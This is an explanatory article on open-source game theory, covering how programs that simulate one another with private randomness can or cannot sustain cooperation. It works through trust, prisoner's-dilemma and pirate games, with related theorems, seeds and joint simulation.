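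Kovařík and colleagues find that a simulator without such a commitment can still benefit if it has a milder response available. In one version of their loan game, Alice has the option of trusting Bob's robot partly, which halves the profit and reduces what the robot can steal. If the robot cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, she prefers partial trust, and Bob earns less, so he has a reason not to let the robot's cooperation fall below that rate.

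### When both players have to watch

Player 2 didn't need to check player 1's behavior, so it could submit a program that always plays fair. But in the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 would defect against a program that always cooperates, so each program has to simulate the other. If each takes fresh samples of the other, the number of simulations multiplies.

Suppose each program acts at once with probability ε and otherwise runs the other program twice on fresh random numbers. Both simulations must finish before the program can act, just as when Oesterheld's earlier program simulated two opponents, so for ε below 1/2 the programs again halt with probability ε/(1 − ε). To see why it can't be higher, let *f*(*t*) be the probability that the simulations are nested at most *t* levels deep. Then *f*(0) = ε, and

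*f*(*t*) = ε + (1 − ε) × *f*(*t* − 1)².

Cooper and colleagues point out that if *f*(*t* − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), then

*f*(*t*) ≤ ε + ε²/(1 − ε) = ε/(1 − ε).

Since *f*(0) is below this limit, no later value can exceed the limit. When ε is 0.1, the values 0.1, 0.109, 0.1107, 0.1110, ... approach 1/9.

Oesterheld described the same process to Filan as a tree in which some branches die off, but more slowly than new ones appear. With ε at 0.1, each program starts 1.8 simulations on average. Raising ε to 1/2 lowers the average to 1, and the programs then halt with probability 1. But the chance of seeing a deviation is at most *q* times the average number of samples, so it is again no more than *q*, and the second sample doesn't help against rare deviations.

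The two players can divide the samples unevenly. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program *m*₁ times on average, and player 2's runs player 1's *m*₂ times. Each run of player 1's program then leads to an average of *m*₁ × *m*₂ more runs of that program two levels down, and the process is sure to end if this product is below 1. Player 1 can sample twice if player 2 samples less than half the time. In the trust game *m*₂ is 0, so *m*₁ can be as large as player 1 likes. But if *G* is twice *L* for both players, each has to sample the other twice, so no division keeps the product below 1.

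Grounded simulation programs avoid this explosion by reusing a single list, but that is also what makes the persistent coin work.

### Fresh samples from earlier time steps

A program can take independent samples and still halt if it only simulates players at lower time steps than its own. Suppose a program at time step 5 takes ten samples of its opponent at step 3. It makes ten lists that all give a time step of 3 but otherwise share no numbers. A simulated program at step 3 can only simulate players at steps 2, 1 and 0, so the nesting is never more than five levels deep.

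The number of runs grows quickly, though. If each program takes *k* samples of its opponent at every lower step, a program at step *t* needs (1 + *k*)^*t* runs, including its own. With *k* = 10 and *t* = 5, that is 161,051 runs.

The persistent coin no longer helps a deviator, because each sample tosses it again. But a program never sees what the others do at its own time step or later ones. Suppose both players in the trust game draw their time steps as before with ε at 0.1, and player 1 takes a thousand samples at every lower step. Player 2 submits a program that is greedy only if its time step is 13 or higher, which has probability 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. Player 1 can see this only from step 14 onwards, which has probability 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. Player 2's expected payoff is about 2.33, the same as with the persistent coin and a single sample. The thousand samples make no difference, because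 one sample is enough to show the greed at any step where player 1 can see it.

Capping the time step would make things worse. Nobody could observe a player at the highest step, so that player could safely deviate, as in the last round of a repeated game whose length everyone knows. The cap does no harm if that player gains nothing by deviating, like player 1 in the trust game.

Cooper and colleagues suggest combining independent samples with different time-step distributions for different players. In the trust game, player 2 can always be at the lowest step and player 1 one step higher, which is how the program with two runs works. Smaller differences help too. If player 1 in the last example uses an ε of 0.05 while player 2 keeps 0.1, player 1 reaches step 14 with probability 0.49 instead of 0.23. The same deviation then brings player 2 only about 1.55.

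Neither change is enough by itself. A smaller ε doesn't help an ordinary grounded simulation program against a persistent coin. Giving player 1 later time steps makes it harder for player 2 to monitor player 1. With this change, player 1 is at step 13 or higher 51 per cent of the time, but player 2 reaches step 14 only 23 per cent of the time. This would be a problem in a game where player 1 also had an incentive to deviate.

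### A program that combines the two ideas

Cooper and colleagues sketch such a program as Algorithm 3. In outline, player *i*'s program does the following.

```
Input:  the other players' programs, and a list r0, r1, r2, ...
1.  T = player i's time step, determined by r0
2.  for each step t below T, and for each player j:
3.      if t is at least t0:
            run j's program once at step t;
            record its action
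4.      if t is below t0:
            run j's program k times at step t, on separate lists;
            record how often it takes each action
5.      record whether these actions are consistent with the
            agreed program for j
6.  output the action that policy π prescribes
            after this record
```

The printed version starts its loop at *T*, but the accompanying text requires the simulated steps to be lower than *T*. Otherwise, two programs at the same step could simulate each other forever.

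Line 1 divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval for each time step, whose length is the probability of that step. The two players can divide the range differently. Suppose both use lengths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and player 1's list begins 0.80, 0.41, 0.06, 0.88, 0.35. The first number lies between 0.75 and 0.875, which is the interval for step 2, so player 1 is at step 2.

To take two samples of player 2 at step 1, the program splits the remaining numbers into two lists, one beginning 0.41, 0.88 and the other 0.06, 0.35. It then moves the first number of each list into step 1's interval, 0.5 to 0.75, so 0.41 becomes 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.41 = 0.6025 and 0.06 becomes 0.515. For samples at step 0, it uses the same two lists but moves their first numbers into the interval from 0 to 0.5. A coin that player 2 hides later in the list has two independent values at each step.

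The consistency check in line 5 distinguishes players who deviate from players who punish someone else's deviation. With independent samples, the order of events no longer separates the two. For example, pirate 2 may hire a lawyer in a simulation because pirate 1 defected in a nested run that is missing from pirate 3's record.

Pirate 3's program therefore works out what the agreed program would have done in pirate 2's place. It takes the list it gave pirate 2, runs the simulations that the agreed program would run on that list, and computes the agreed program's response to the results. Where the agreed program would simulate itself, pirate 3 runs the program that pirate 2 submitted. Pirate 2 passes the check if the agreed program would also have hired a lawyer, and has deviated if it would have cooperated. In steps with *k* samples, a player passes only if all *k* actions are consistent.

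The check compares actions, not program text, so a reworded program can pass. But it may wrongly flag a program that uses different entries in the list to make its random choices, even if those choices have the right probabilities.

Having *k* samples at the early steps also lets the punishers estimate *q*. This helps the pirates, who need one punishment for rare defections and another for frequent ones. Suppose pirate 1 uses a persistent coin to defect three times out of four, and pirates 2 and 3 each see five independent samples. Each misses the defection with probability (1/4)⁵, about one in a thousand, so they can almost always both hire lawyers. This leaves pirate 1 with about 9 pieces, instead of 10.75 with one sample each.

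From step *t*₀ onwards, the program takes only one sample per step. Cooper and colleagues hope that this will be enough, because players rarely reach such late steps. A player who deviates only there does so with low probability, so almost everyone else still keeps to the agreement. The punishers could then use whatever action hurts the deviator most under those conditions. But the sampling rule applies here too, so if *G* is larger than the total that the others can take by acting alone, they have to detect such deviations more often than they happen. Whether they can depends on the time-step distributions.

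### A conjecture without a proof

Conjecture 1 in the paper by Cooper and colleagues describes a game without programs. Each player privately draws a time step and, for every lower step, sees samples of what each other player would do there. The player sees *k* independent samples of each other player at each step below *t*₀, and a smaller fixed number at each step from *t*₀ onwards. Each sample comes with the observations the sampled player was responding to, which serve the same purpose as the consistency check. The player then chooses a strategy.

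The conjecture's premise is that an equilibrium of this game has certain payoffs. The printed statement omits the conclusion, which is evidently that programs of the new kind can sustain the same payoffs. Cooper and colleagues hypothesise this result but do not prove it. A proof would let people look for equilibria without working out every program a deviator could write, but it would not show how far these equilibria fall short of the limit that the paper proves for all programs that use others only by running them.

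In the interview published in February 2026, Filan asked Oesterheld what remained to be done. Oesterheld said he didn't think there was a full characterisation for general simulating programs without shared randomness. He called the gaps "somewhat small holes to fill in" and did not mention a proof of the conjecture.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, cite the AAAI paper but focus on programs that prove things about each other, because naive mutual simulation can recurse forever. They also study programs that have only partial information about their opponent, and find in prisoner's dilemma experiments that more information makes more cooperation sustainable. Programs in their model give one definite action for each input, so a private coin can't hide a deviation.

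## Is there a limit that no simulating program can pass?

More samples and uneven time steps make fairness possible in the trust game, but they aren't enough in the pirate game. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs that can only simulate each other can keep all three pirates cooperating, however many simulations they run, although programs that compare their source texts can.

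### What counts as a simulating program

Cooper and colleagues call a program simulationist if it uses the submitted programs only by running them. It may run any of them, including itself, on any list of random numbers. It may also choose the opponents they face in the simulation, but each opponent must be either a submitted program or a simulationist one.

The definition is recursive. A program that always defects is simulationist because it runs no other program. A program that runs its opponent against that constant defector is therefore simulationist too, and so is one that runs its opponent against this second program. Grounded simulation programs qualify because they only run submitted programs against each other.

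Without the rule about opponents, a program could find out what another program's text contains without reading it. Suppose player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma writes a helper program that cooperates if its opponent's text contains an extra space and defects otherwise. Player 1's own program then runs player 2's program against the helper. If player 2 has submitted Oesterheld's earlier program, that program will usually simulate the helper and copy its action, which gives player 1 good evidence of whether player 2's text contains the extra space. Oesterheld told Filan that unrestricted helpers would indirectly bring back the dependence on text.

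With three players, two could work together to check the third player's text. Player 2's program stores a reference text for player 3. When it runs, it simulates its first opponent playing against player 3's program and the reference text. Player 1's program runs player 2's program with a helper in player 1's place, so the helper receives both texts and can compare them. The helper plays one action if they match and another if not, and player 1's program can read the result from player 2's simulated action. A harmless rewording of player 3's program could then change what player 1 does.

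### Threatening to run forever

The proof also needs a condition on halting. A deviation counts against an equilibrium only if every program still halts, so a program could keep a deviation from counting by looping forever whenever it detected an unwelcome action.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once, defects if that program cooperates, and loops forever otherwise. Player 2's program always cooperates, so player 1 earns 4 and player 2 earns 0. If player 2 switched to a program that sometimes defected, player 1's program would sometimes loop, so the switch would not count as a deviation. The pair would therefore count as an equilibrium, even though player 2's minimax payoff is 1.

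Cooper and colleagues therefore require programs to halt "output independently". The programs must halt against each other with probability 1, and must still do so if one player switches to any other program that halts on every input where the old one did. Player 1's looping program fails this condition, because a program that always defects halts on every input but makes player 1's program loop. When the condition holds, any player can switch to a program that just plays a fixed strategy, and the programs will still halt, so no equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax payoff. Grounded simulation programs meet the condition because the random numbers alone determine when their simulations stop.

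### Deviating only at great depth

A simulation can start further simulations. The depth of a run is the length of the longest chain of nested simulations inside it. A run that starts no simulations has depth 0, and one that starts only simulations of depth 0 has depth 1. The depth depends on the random list, and it is finite whenever the program halts.

For grounded simulation programs with a common ε, depth equals the time step. In the trust game where player 1 samples twice, player 2's depth is always 0 and player 1's is always 1. Cooper and colleagues think depth justifies the picture of a simulated repeated game, since it gives every simulationist program a time step, including programs that never draw one.

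A deviator can use the depth to decide when to deviate. In the proof, player *i* chooses a cut-off *t* and a substitute strategy and submits the following program.

```
Input:  the other players' programs, and a list r0, r1, r2, ...
1.  if these are not the agreed programs, run player i's
        agreed program on them and copy its action
2.  otherwise, run player i's agreed program on them and
        measure the depth of the run
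3.  if the depth is below t, copy its action
4.  if the depth is t or more, play the substitute strategy
```

A simulation always has a smaller depth than the run that contains it. If another player's run has depth at most *t*, every simulation of player *i* inside it has depth at most *t* − 1, where the new program behaves exactly as the agreed one would. The other player's program therefore gets the same results as before and plays its agreed part. It can respond to the deviation only at depth *t* + 1 or more.

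Suppose pirate 1 defects from depth 2 onwards.

| Depth of pirate 2's run | Depths at which it can run pirate 1's program | What pirate 2 can observe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | nothing |
| 1 | 0 | cooperation |
| 2 | 0, 1 | cooperation |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | defection at depth 2 |

Pirate 2 can't avoid this by choosing the lists more cleverly. A program might search for lists that send pirate 1's program to depth 2, but running pirate 1's program on one of them raises the searching program's own depth to at least 3. Testing pirate 1's program against helpers also fails, because line 1 compares texts. A simulationist program may not do that, but only the agreed programs have to be simulationist, and an equilibrium has to withstand any program a deviator might submit.

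The argument doesn't apply to Tennenholtz's programs, because a program that could read pirate 1's text would detect the change immediately, at any depth.

### The theorem

Theorem 8 in the paper turns this into a game without programs. Each player privately and independently draws a time step, sees the exact strategy that each other player would use at every lower step, and then chooses a strategy.

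If simulationist programs that meet the halting condition sustain certain payoffs, then this game must have time-step distributions and strategies that give the same payoffs, and under which no player gains by switching to one fixed strategy from some step onwards. The players in this game see whole strategies, as if they had taken infinitely many samples at each lower step, so no program can pass the limit by taking more samples.

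Theorem 12 states the same limit as a formula. It is simplest when each player has agreed to a single action. For a cut-off *t*, let *q* be the probability that player *i*'s depth is at least *t*, and let *p*ⱼ be the probability that player *j*'s depth is at least *t* + 1. Then for some distributions of the depths, every player *i* must satisfy

*v*ᵢ ≥ max over *t* and *s*ᵢ′ of [ min over *s*ⱼ′ of *u*ᵢ( (1 − *q*)*s*ᵢ + *q* *s*ᵢ′ , (1 − *p*ⱼ)*s*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ *s*ⱼ′ ) ],

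where the part after the comma applies to every player *j* other than *i*. If the agreed strategies are mixed, the players may mix differently at different depths, and the full formula keeps track of this.

The formula resembles the condition for grounded simulation programs, but it favors the punishers in two ways. They can detect a deviation more often than it happens, since *p*ⱼ can exceed *q* if player *j*'s simulations tend to go deeper than player *i*'s. They also choose their response after learning the cut-off and the substitute strategy, whereas grounded simulation programs need a single set of responses that works for every *q*. If an outcome fails even this condition, no simulationist programs can sustain it.

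### Why the pirates still can't cooperate

Only constant cooperation gives each pirate 10 pieces, because every other combination of actions yields fewer than 30 in total. So any programs that achieve this outcome must cooperate at every depth.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability *q*, and both of the others hire lawyers with probability *p*, independently of what pirate 1 does. Pirate 1's expected payoff is

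10 + 4*q* − (1 + 4*q*)*p*.

This is at most 10 only if

*p* ≥ 4*q* / (4*q* + 1).

In the best case for the punishers, pirate 3 always notices the defection, and pirate 2 must then notice it with at least this probability.

With cut-off 0, pirate 1 always defects. Pirate 2 must notice this with probability at least 4/5, so its depth must be at least 1 with that probability. But pirate 2 could then deviate by defecting at every depth from 1 onwards. Pirate 1 would have to notice that, and can do so only at depth 2 or more. The argument continues in this way, alternating between the two pirates.

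| Deviator | Defects from depth | Probability of defecting is at least | Watcher | Must reach depth | With probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1 | 0 | 1 | Pirate 2 | 1 | 0.800 |
| Pirate 2 | 1 | 0.800 | Pirate 1 | 2 | 0.762 |
| Pirate 1 | 2 | 0.762 | Pirate 2 | 3 | 0.753 |
| Pirate 2 | 3 | 0.753 | Pirate 1 | 4 | 0.751 |

After *n* steps the required probability is 3/(4 − 4^(−*n*)), which approaches 3/4 from above. Pirate 1 would therefore have to reach every even depth with a probability above 3/4. That is impossible if pirate 1's program halts, because its depth is finite, so the probability of reaching depth *t* must shrink towards 0 as *t* grows.

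Cooper and colleagues present the same contradiction more briefly. They take the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, then apply the inequality twice to show that pirate 1 must also reach a greater depth with at least that probability.

The pirates can't switch to the other punishment at any point in this chain. Even if both of the others always defect, pirate 1 or pirate 2 gets at least 14*q* from defecting with probability *q*. This exceeds 10 when *q* is above 5/7 (about 0.714), and the chain never goes below 0.75. Mixing the two punishments doesn't help, for the same reason as before.

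Pirate 3 appears only as a watcher, because pirates 1 and 2 can punish pirate 3 effectively at any *q* by both defecting.

The margin between 0.714 and 0.75 is narrow. If a defector got 13 pieces instead of 14, the first step would require pirate 2 to notice with a probability of only 0.75. A pirate who defected that often would get 9.75 pieces if the others always defected in response. The defection punishment would then be available at the second step, and the chain would end there. The result is specific to these payoffs and doesn't imply that every punishment requiring two players fails.

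For programs with ordinary time steps, the deviator's gain is quite large. Suppose pirates 2 and 3 could see pirate 1's exact strategy at every lower step, and ε is 0.1 for everyone. Pirate 1 could defect whenever it is at time step 2 or above, which has probability 0.81. Each of the others would be at step 3 or above with probability 0.729, and both would be with probability 0.53. Pirate 1 would get 10.99 pieces if pirates 2 and 3 responded with lawyers and 11.48 if they responded by defecting.

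As Cooper and colleagues conclude, simulation-based programs can't attain Tennenholtz's folk theorem without shared randomness.

### Which two-player outcomes survive?

The same chain of requirements applies to two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects with probability *q* gains *q*, and loses 3 each time the other player defects in response. To deter this, the other player must respond with probability at least *q*/3. Each step divides the required probability by 3, so it soon becomes negligible, and the depths can be finite.

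It is different if both players are in the position that player 2 had in the trust game.

| | Player 2 is fair | Player 2 is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is fair** | 2, 2 | 0, 6 |
| **Player 1 is greedy** | 6, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both players agree to be fair. Each player's minimax payoff is 0, so text-comparing programs can sustain this agreement. If one player is greedy with probability *q* and the other responds by being greedy with probability *p*, the first player gets an average of (1 − *p*)(2 + 4*q*). For this to be at most 2, *p* must be at least 2*q*/(2*q* + 1).

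| Game | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Both fair | 1 | 0.667 | 0.571 | 0.533 | 0.516 | 0.5 |
| Pirates | 1 | 0.800 | 0.762 | 0.753 | 0.751 | 0.75 |

By Theorem 12, no simulationist programs with private randomness can keep both players fair in this game. Such programs therefore cannot always reach an outcome above the minimax payoffs, even with only two players.

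However, the players in this game could agree on something better than always being fair. If each were independently greedy a quarter of the time, each would get 2.25 on average. Cooper and colleagues show that for two players, the theorem excludes only outcomes that leave room for this kind of improvement.

They define the class in two parts. The outcome must be strictly Pareto optimal, which means that any other pair of strategies leaves at least one player with less. There is also a requirement about small deviations. Take what a player gains or loses if player 1 alone switches from *s*₁ to some *s*₁′, and add what the same player gains or loses if player 2 alone switches from *s*₂ to some *s*₂′. For at least one player *i*, the total must be negative:

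[*u*ᵢ(*s*₁′, *s*₂) − *v*ᵢ] + [*u*ᵢ(*s*₁, *s*₂′) − *v*ᵢ] < 0.

This has to hold for every pair of switches except the one where neither player changes anything. The printed definition subtracts *v*ᵢ only once, which is correct only if the agreed payoffs are 0, as the proof assumes.

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma belongs to the class. If player 1 defects with probability *x* and player 2 with probability *y*, player 1's total gain is *x* − 3*y* and player 2's is *y* − 3*x*. These can't both be zero or more unless *x* and *y* are 0. Sending the money and being fair in the original trust game also belongs to the class, because player 1 loses if either player deviates. The agreement to be fair is outside the class in the game where both players are in player 2's position, because if each were greedy one time in a hundred, each would gain about 0.04 from their own greed and lose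 only about 0.02 from the other's.

By Theorem 13, any two-player outcome in this class that gives both players strictly more than the minimax payoff satisfies the condition in Theorem 12. The proof shows that the chain of requirements shrinks to zero. Suppose player 1 deviates with probability *q*, and player 2 punishes just often enough for player 1 to break even. Since no change can leave both players at least as well off, player 2 must be worse off than under the agreement. So if player 2 instead deviated with that punishment probability, player 1 could deter it by responding with a probability slightly below *q*. The required probability therefore falls every two steps. The requirement about small deviations ensures that it falls by at least a fixed proportion each time, even close to zero.

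This doesn't show that programs can sustain these outcomes. The theorem covers only deviators who use a cut-off, and it assumes that the punishers see exact strategies, whereas real programs would have only samples. Cooper and colleagues leave open whether suitable programs always exist, and suggest that something like their Algorithm 3 might work. When Filan asked about open problems, Oesterheld recalled a similar question about Pareto-optimal outcomes for two players, though he wasn't sure he had it exactly right.

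### Watching in both directions

With more than two players, the time-step distribution can affect whether an outcome passes the test. Cooper and colleagues show this with the example of the government and its 99 citizens, who have agreed on democracy and paying taxes. The citizens are also tempted to deviate, because they gain by evading taxes in a democracy.

| | Citizen pays | Citizen evades |
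|---|---|---|
| **Democracy** | 0 | 1 |
| **Dictatorship** | −0.1 | −10 |

The government can punish evasion by becoming a dictatorship. If a citizen rarely evades, evasion and dictatorship hardly ever happen together. The citizen gains 1 from each act of evasion and loses only 0.1 each time the government is a dictatorship while the citizen is paying. The government therefore has to become a dictatorship about ten times as often as the citizen evades to cancel the gain.

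Suppose all the time steps are geometrically distributed, as they are for grounded simulation programs. Each player's chance of reaching a given step then falls by a constant factor from one step to the next, though the factor may differ between players. The government can notice rare evasion at late steps ten times as often as it happens only if its chance of reaching those steps falls more slowly than any citizen's. Because the factors are constant, the government then reaches every step above 0 more often than any citizen does.

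That makes it too hard for the citizens to watch the government. Take the last step that the government reaches with probability at least 0.93, and suppose it becomes a dictatorship from there onwards. Each citizen can notice only at the next step or later, and gets there with probability below 0.93. The probability that all 99 evade together and overthrow the government is therefore below 0.93⁹⁹. Even if some citizens always evade when the government is a democracy, its gain is at least

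0.93 − 10 × 0.07 − 101 × 0.93⁹⁹ ≈ 0.15.

Cooper and colleagues give this gain as about 0.23, which is the sum of the first two terms without the third. The gain is positive with or without the third term, so geometric time steps can't sustain the agreement.

They then give time steps that do pass the test.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government** | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.198 |
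| **Each citizen** | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

From step 2 onwards, everyone has a 99 per cent chance of continuing to the next step. The government is usually at step 0 and the citizens at step 1, so all 99 citizens can see a government that is always a dictatorship. But the government reaches the late steps about 20 times as often as any one citizen, so it can respond to rare evasion often enough.

| Deviation | Probability of deviating | Probability that each watcher notices | Deviator's gain |
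|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship at every step | 1 | 1 | −100 |
| Dictatorship from step 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −4.84 |
| One citizen always evades | 1 | 0.198 | −1.18 |
| One citizen evades from step 2 | 0.01 | 0.196 | −0.03 |

In the second row, the citizens almost never all evade at once. But with 99 of them, at least one evades 63 per cent of the time, and the government loses 10 when this happens in a democracy. Later cut-offs make deviations and responses rarer in the same proportion, and the deviator still loses. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude a democracy in which everyone pays taxes, although Cooper and colleagues don't construct programs that achieve it.

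## Can the players create shared randomness themselves?

Players without a common source of random numbers can make one by writing random bits into their programs. Cooper and colleagues propose this in an appendix and leave exploring it to future work. This could recover most of what private randomness loses, but the programs would have to read part of each other's text.

### Seeds inside the programs

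Each player draws a string of *k* random bits, called a seed, and writes it into their program before submitting it. When the programs run, each one combines all the seeds with exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Each program then puts the result into a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. This list determines the time steps. Since all the programs combine the same seeds, they all get the same list.

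Suppose *k* is 3. Player 1 draws one of the eight possible seeds, each with probability 1/8, and player 2 tries to influence the result by always writing 011.

| Player 1's seed | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Combined with 011** | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 |

Each result appears once, so each still has probability 1/8. A different seed from player 2 would only reorder the second row. With more players, the result is uniform as long as one player's seed is uniform and independent of the others, even if all the other players coordinate their seeds.

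One bit each would be enough for the two people with two meeting places. They could go to the first place if the combined bit is 0 and to the second if it is 1. They would always meet and use each place half the time.

Player 2 must choose a seed without knowing player 1's. Otherwise player 2 could pick a seed that led to a time step of 0, where nobody has a history, and earn 4 in the prisoner's dilemma by submitting a program that always defects. The seed must also be a fixed string, because player 2's program can read player 1's text when it runs. If the program could calculate its own seed then, player 2 would control the result.

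However, no player gains by drawing a seed carefully. If player 1 draws uniformly, player 2 does just as well by always writing 000. But if player 1 can count on player 2 writing 000, then player 1 alone controls the result.

A deviator could also toss a coin while writing the program, and submit one that always defects if the coin lands on heads. This hides nothing from the other programs, because they simulate whichever program the deviator submitted. The private numbers a program receives when it runs are still a danger, so the programs also need the special symbol that marks their use.

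### The last time step

A seed of *k* bits can produce at most 2^*k* different lists, so there is a highest possible time step. As with any cap on time steps, a program at the highest one can safely defect.

With 3-bit seeds, the programs reach that step in at least one game in eight. With 128-bit seeds and ε at 0.1, the highest time step would be about 850, and only about one seed in 2^128 would lead to it. Cooper and colleagues point out that the possible gain goes to zero as *k* grows. They also hope it would be very hard to exploit in practice, because a player would have to compute all the possible lists.

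Kovarik and colleagues analyse a similar limit for their joint simulation device. Suppose the device runs each of the first three nested simulations with probability 0.8 and never runs a fourth. This corresponds to a repeated game with four rounds, which are the real one with probabilities 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. (The printed example lists four chances of 0.8, but these probabilities belong to three.)

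In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects only in the fourth round gains 1 with probability 0.512, so both players have an incentive to do it. If both will defect in the fourth round anyway, neither can use that round to punish a defection in the third, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Some other games allow cooperation even when the players know which round is last.

A finite seed therefore can't make constant cooperation an exact equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. With a long seed, a deviator who defects only at the last step gains a negligible amount.

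### Starting a simulation at an earlier step

The appendix doesn't specify how a program would put its simulations at earlier time steps. When the shared list comes from outside, a program removes the first few numbers before passing it on. With seeds, a simulated program could reconstruct the full list from the texts. It would then be at the same time step as the program simulating it, and the simulations would never end.

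The simulating program could instead pass on the shortened list as a separate input. But a deviator's program could then cooperate when it received this input and defect otherwise.

One possible solution is to give the simulated program copies of its opponents' texts with new seeds, chosen so that the combined seed produces the shortened list. A deviator who didn't know the original seeds in advance would have no obvious way to recognise the copies. This requires a generator in which each shortened list has its own seed.

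### How much robustness is left?

A program that reads seeds uses more than the other programs' behaviour, so it isn't simulationist. The proof that simulationist programs can't keep all three pirates cooperating therefore doesn't apply to it.

Reading seeds brings back some of the fragility of text comparison. Besides a common ε, the players have to agree on where each seed is stored, how long it is, how to combine the seeds and which generator to use. If player 2 stores the seed 101 as the number 5, player 1's program may read the wrong bits. The two programs would then compute different lists, and the players would be back to private randomness.

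The rest of the program's text can vary. Adding a space or rewriting the program completely makes no difference if the seed stays where the others expect it and the program acts the same way. The players therefore have much less to agree on than if they had to settle every character of a program. They could even agree to count a missing seed as 000, since one uniform seed is enough.

Players without a trusted third party could also all use the same "natural" source of randomness, as DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) note in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. They would again have to agree on which source to use, which was Filan's worry. Players who use seeds don't need an outside source, but they still need a shared convention.

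### Commitments that respond to each other

The same trick works with commitments that aren't computer programs. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea that players might benefit from conditional commitments back at least to Schelling in 1956. In the games Howard studied in 1971, only one player at a time could respond to the other's action, which had to be fixed.

If each player's action depends on the other's, the definition can become circular. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on the commitment games that Kalai and colleagues introduced in 2010, in which each player submits a device that chooses an action based on which devices the others submitted. Two devices can then respond to each other's identity without first working out each other's action.

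An identity can include random bits. If each of the two people choosing a meeting place picks at random between a device labelled 0 and one labelled 1, the labels serve as one-bit seeds. Copy-checking programs could carry seeds too, if they compared everything except the seeds. They could then sustain outcomes that require a shared lottery, which Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out.

But devices that respond to identity are as fragile as copy-checking programs. Peters and Szentes criticised program equilibrium for this in 2012.

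### Programs that reveal their probabilities

DiGiovanni and Clifton start from a different problem, in which players have private information. In one of their examples, a country with a strong army could avoid a war by letting a rival's inspectors in, but the inspectors would also see its weak point. Disclosure is safer if it depends on what the rival has committed to do. The devices in their theorem reveal private information only to players who have submitted the agreed devices.

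They assume that players can verifiably disclose what they know and that all devices receive a common random signal. Their folk theorem says that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible ones that give each player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on that player by sharing information and correlating their actions. They also construct programs that approximately achieve these payoffs and from which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

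Cooper and colleagues describe how these programs would work in an ordinary program game. With probability ε, a program plays its agreed strategy at once. Otherwise it simulates all the others and plays its agreed strategy unless one of them deviates, in which case it punishes the deviator. A shared device makes the random decision to stop simulating, so every branch ends at the same depth.

Because the programs reveal their probabilities, a pirate 1 who defects with probability *q* shows the others *q* itself, however small it is. They both hire lawyers unless the device has stopped the process at once, and pirate 1's expected payoff is

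ε(10 + 4*q*) + (1 − ε) × 9 = 9 + ε + 4ε*q*.

With ε and *q* both at 0.1, this is 9.14, compared with 10 for cooperating.

Pirates 2 and 3 now always punish together. Their punishment still doesn't depend on whether pirate 1 defects in the actual game, but this no longer helps pirate 1, because they punish almost every time. Cooper and colleagues note that with two players, the programs don't need the shared device to halt. In that case, revealing the probabilities is enough to expose a persistent coin.

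This requires more than the ability to run a program, because a program that outputs only an action doesn't reveal its probabilities.

The printed proof of the folk theorem also seems to have a gap when a punishment has to be unpredictable. The proof treats the deviator's action as independent of the punishment, but the punishment comes from the common signal, which the deviator's device also receives. The deviator can therefore predict the punishment, as with the shared sequence in program games.

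### One simulation that everyone watches

Recursive joint simulation gives all players the same evidence without revealing their probabilities. Kovarik and colleagues assume that everyone agrees to let the device run their agents, that the agents can't distinguish a simulation from reality, and that only the real actions affect payoffs. The game is then equivalent to a repeated game, so a folk theorem holds if the device is sufficiently likely to run each further simulation.

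The equivalence also holds from a simulated agent's point of view. If the device refuses 1 per cent of attempts, an agent that has to choose an action has a 1 per cent chance of being real, no matter how many simulations it has watched. If both agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate until they see a defection, an agent that defects would gain 1 with probability 0.01 and lose at least 2 with probability 0.99.

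Joint simulation removes both of the pirates' losses. Pirates 2 and 3 watch the same simulations, so they can punish together. Pirate 1 also can't separate the simulated defections from the real one. If pirate 1 tosses a coin before choosing an agent, the same agent acts at every level. If the agent tosses a new coin at each level, a long history will almost certainly show a defection. The second assumption rules out a coin that has one value in every simulation and another in reality, because it could be used to tell simulation from reality.

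That assumption is easier to satisfy in some settings than in others. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of two donors who each want to give more to a charity if the other does too. Each sends a trusted third party a program that takes the amounts from earlier simulations and returns a donation of up to $100,000. The third party runs the nested simulations and pays only the final amounts. The programs receive only numbers, so they cannot tell when they are being simulated.

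But if the agents had to make the payments from the donors' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banking systems. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptography might replace the third party by letting the players run the simulation jointly, in a way that reveals nothing to anyone if one of them cheats.

They also expect people to use the device only when everyone gains from it, because a player can normally refuse to hand the decision to an agent that the device can simulate.

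### Paying to predict the actual action

When only one player simulates, that player has no other punishers to coordinate with, but the simulation can still differ from what the other player actually does. In Kovařík and colleagues' model, Alice pays to learn the robot's probabilities. They contrast this with a 2023 paper by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in which she pays to learn the robot's actual action.

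In the loan game, learning the action helps, although learning only the probabilities doesn't. Simulation costs Alice $2,000, so she would rather lend blindly if she were sure Bob's robot would cooperate. But if she always lent blindly, Bob would send a robot that steals the loan, so in equilibrium they both randomise.

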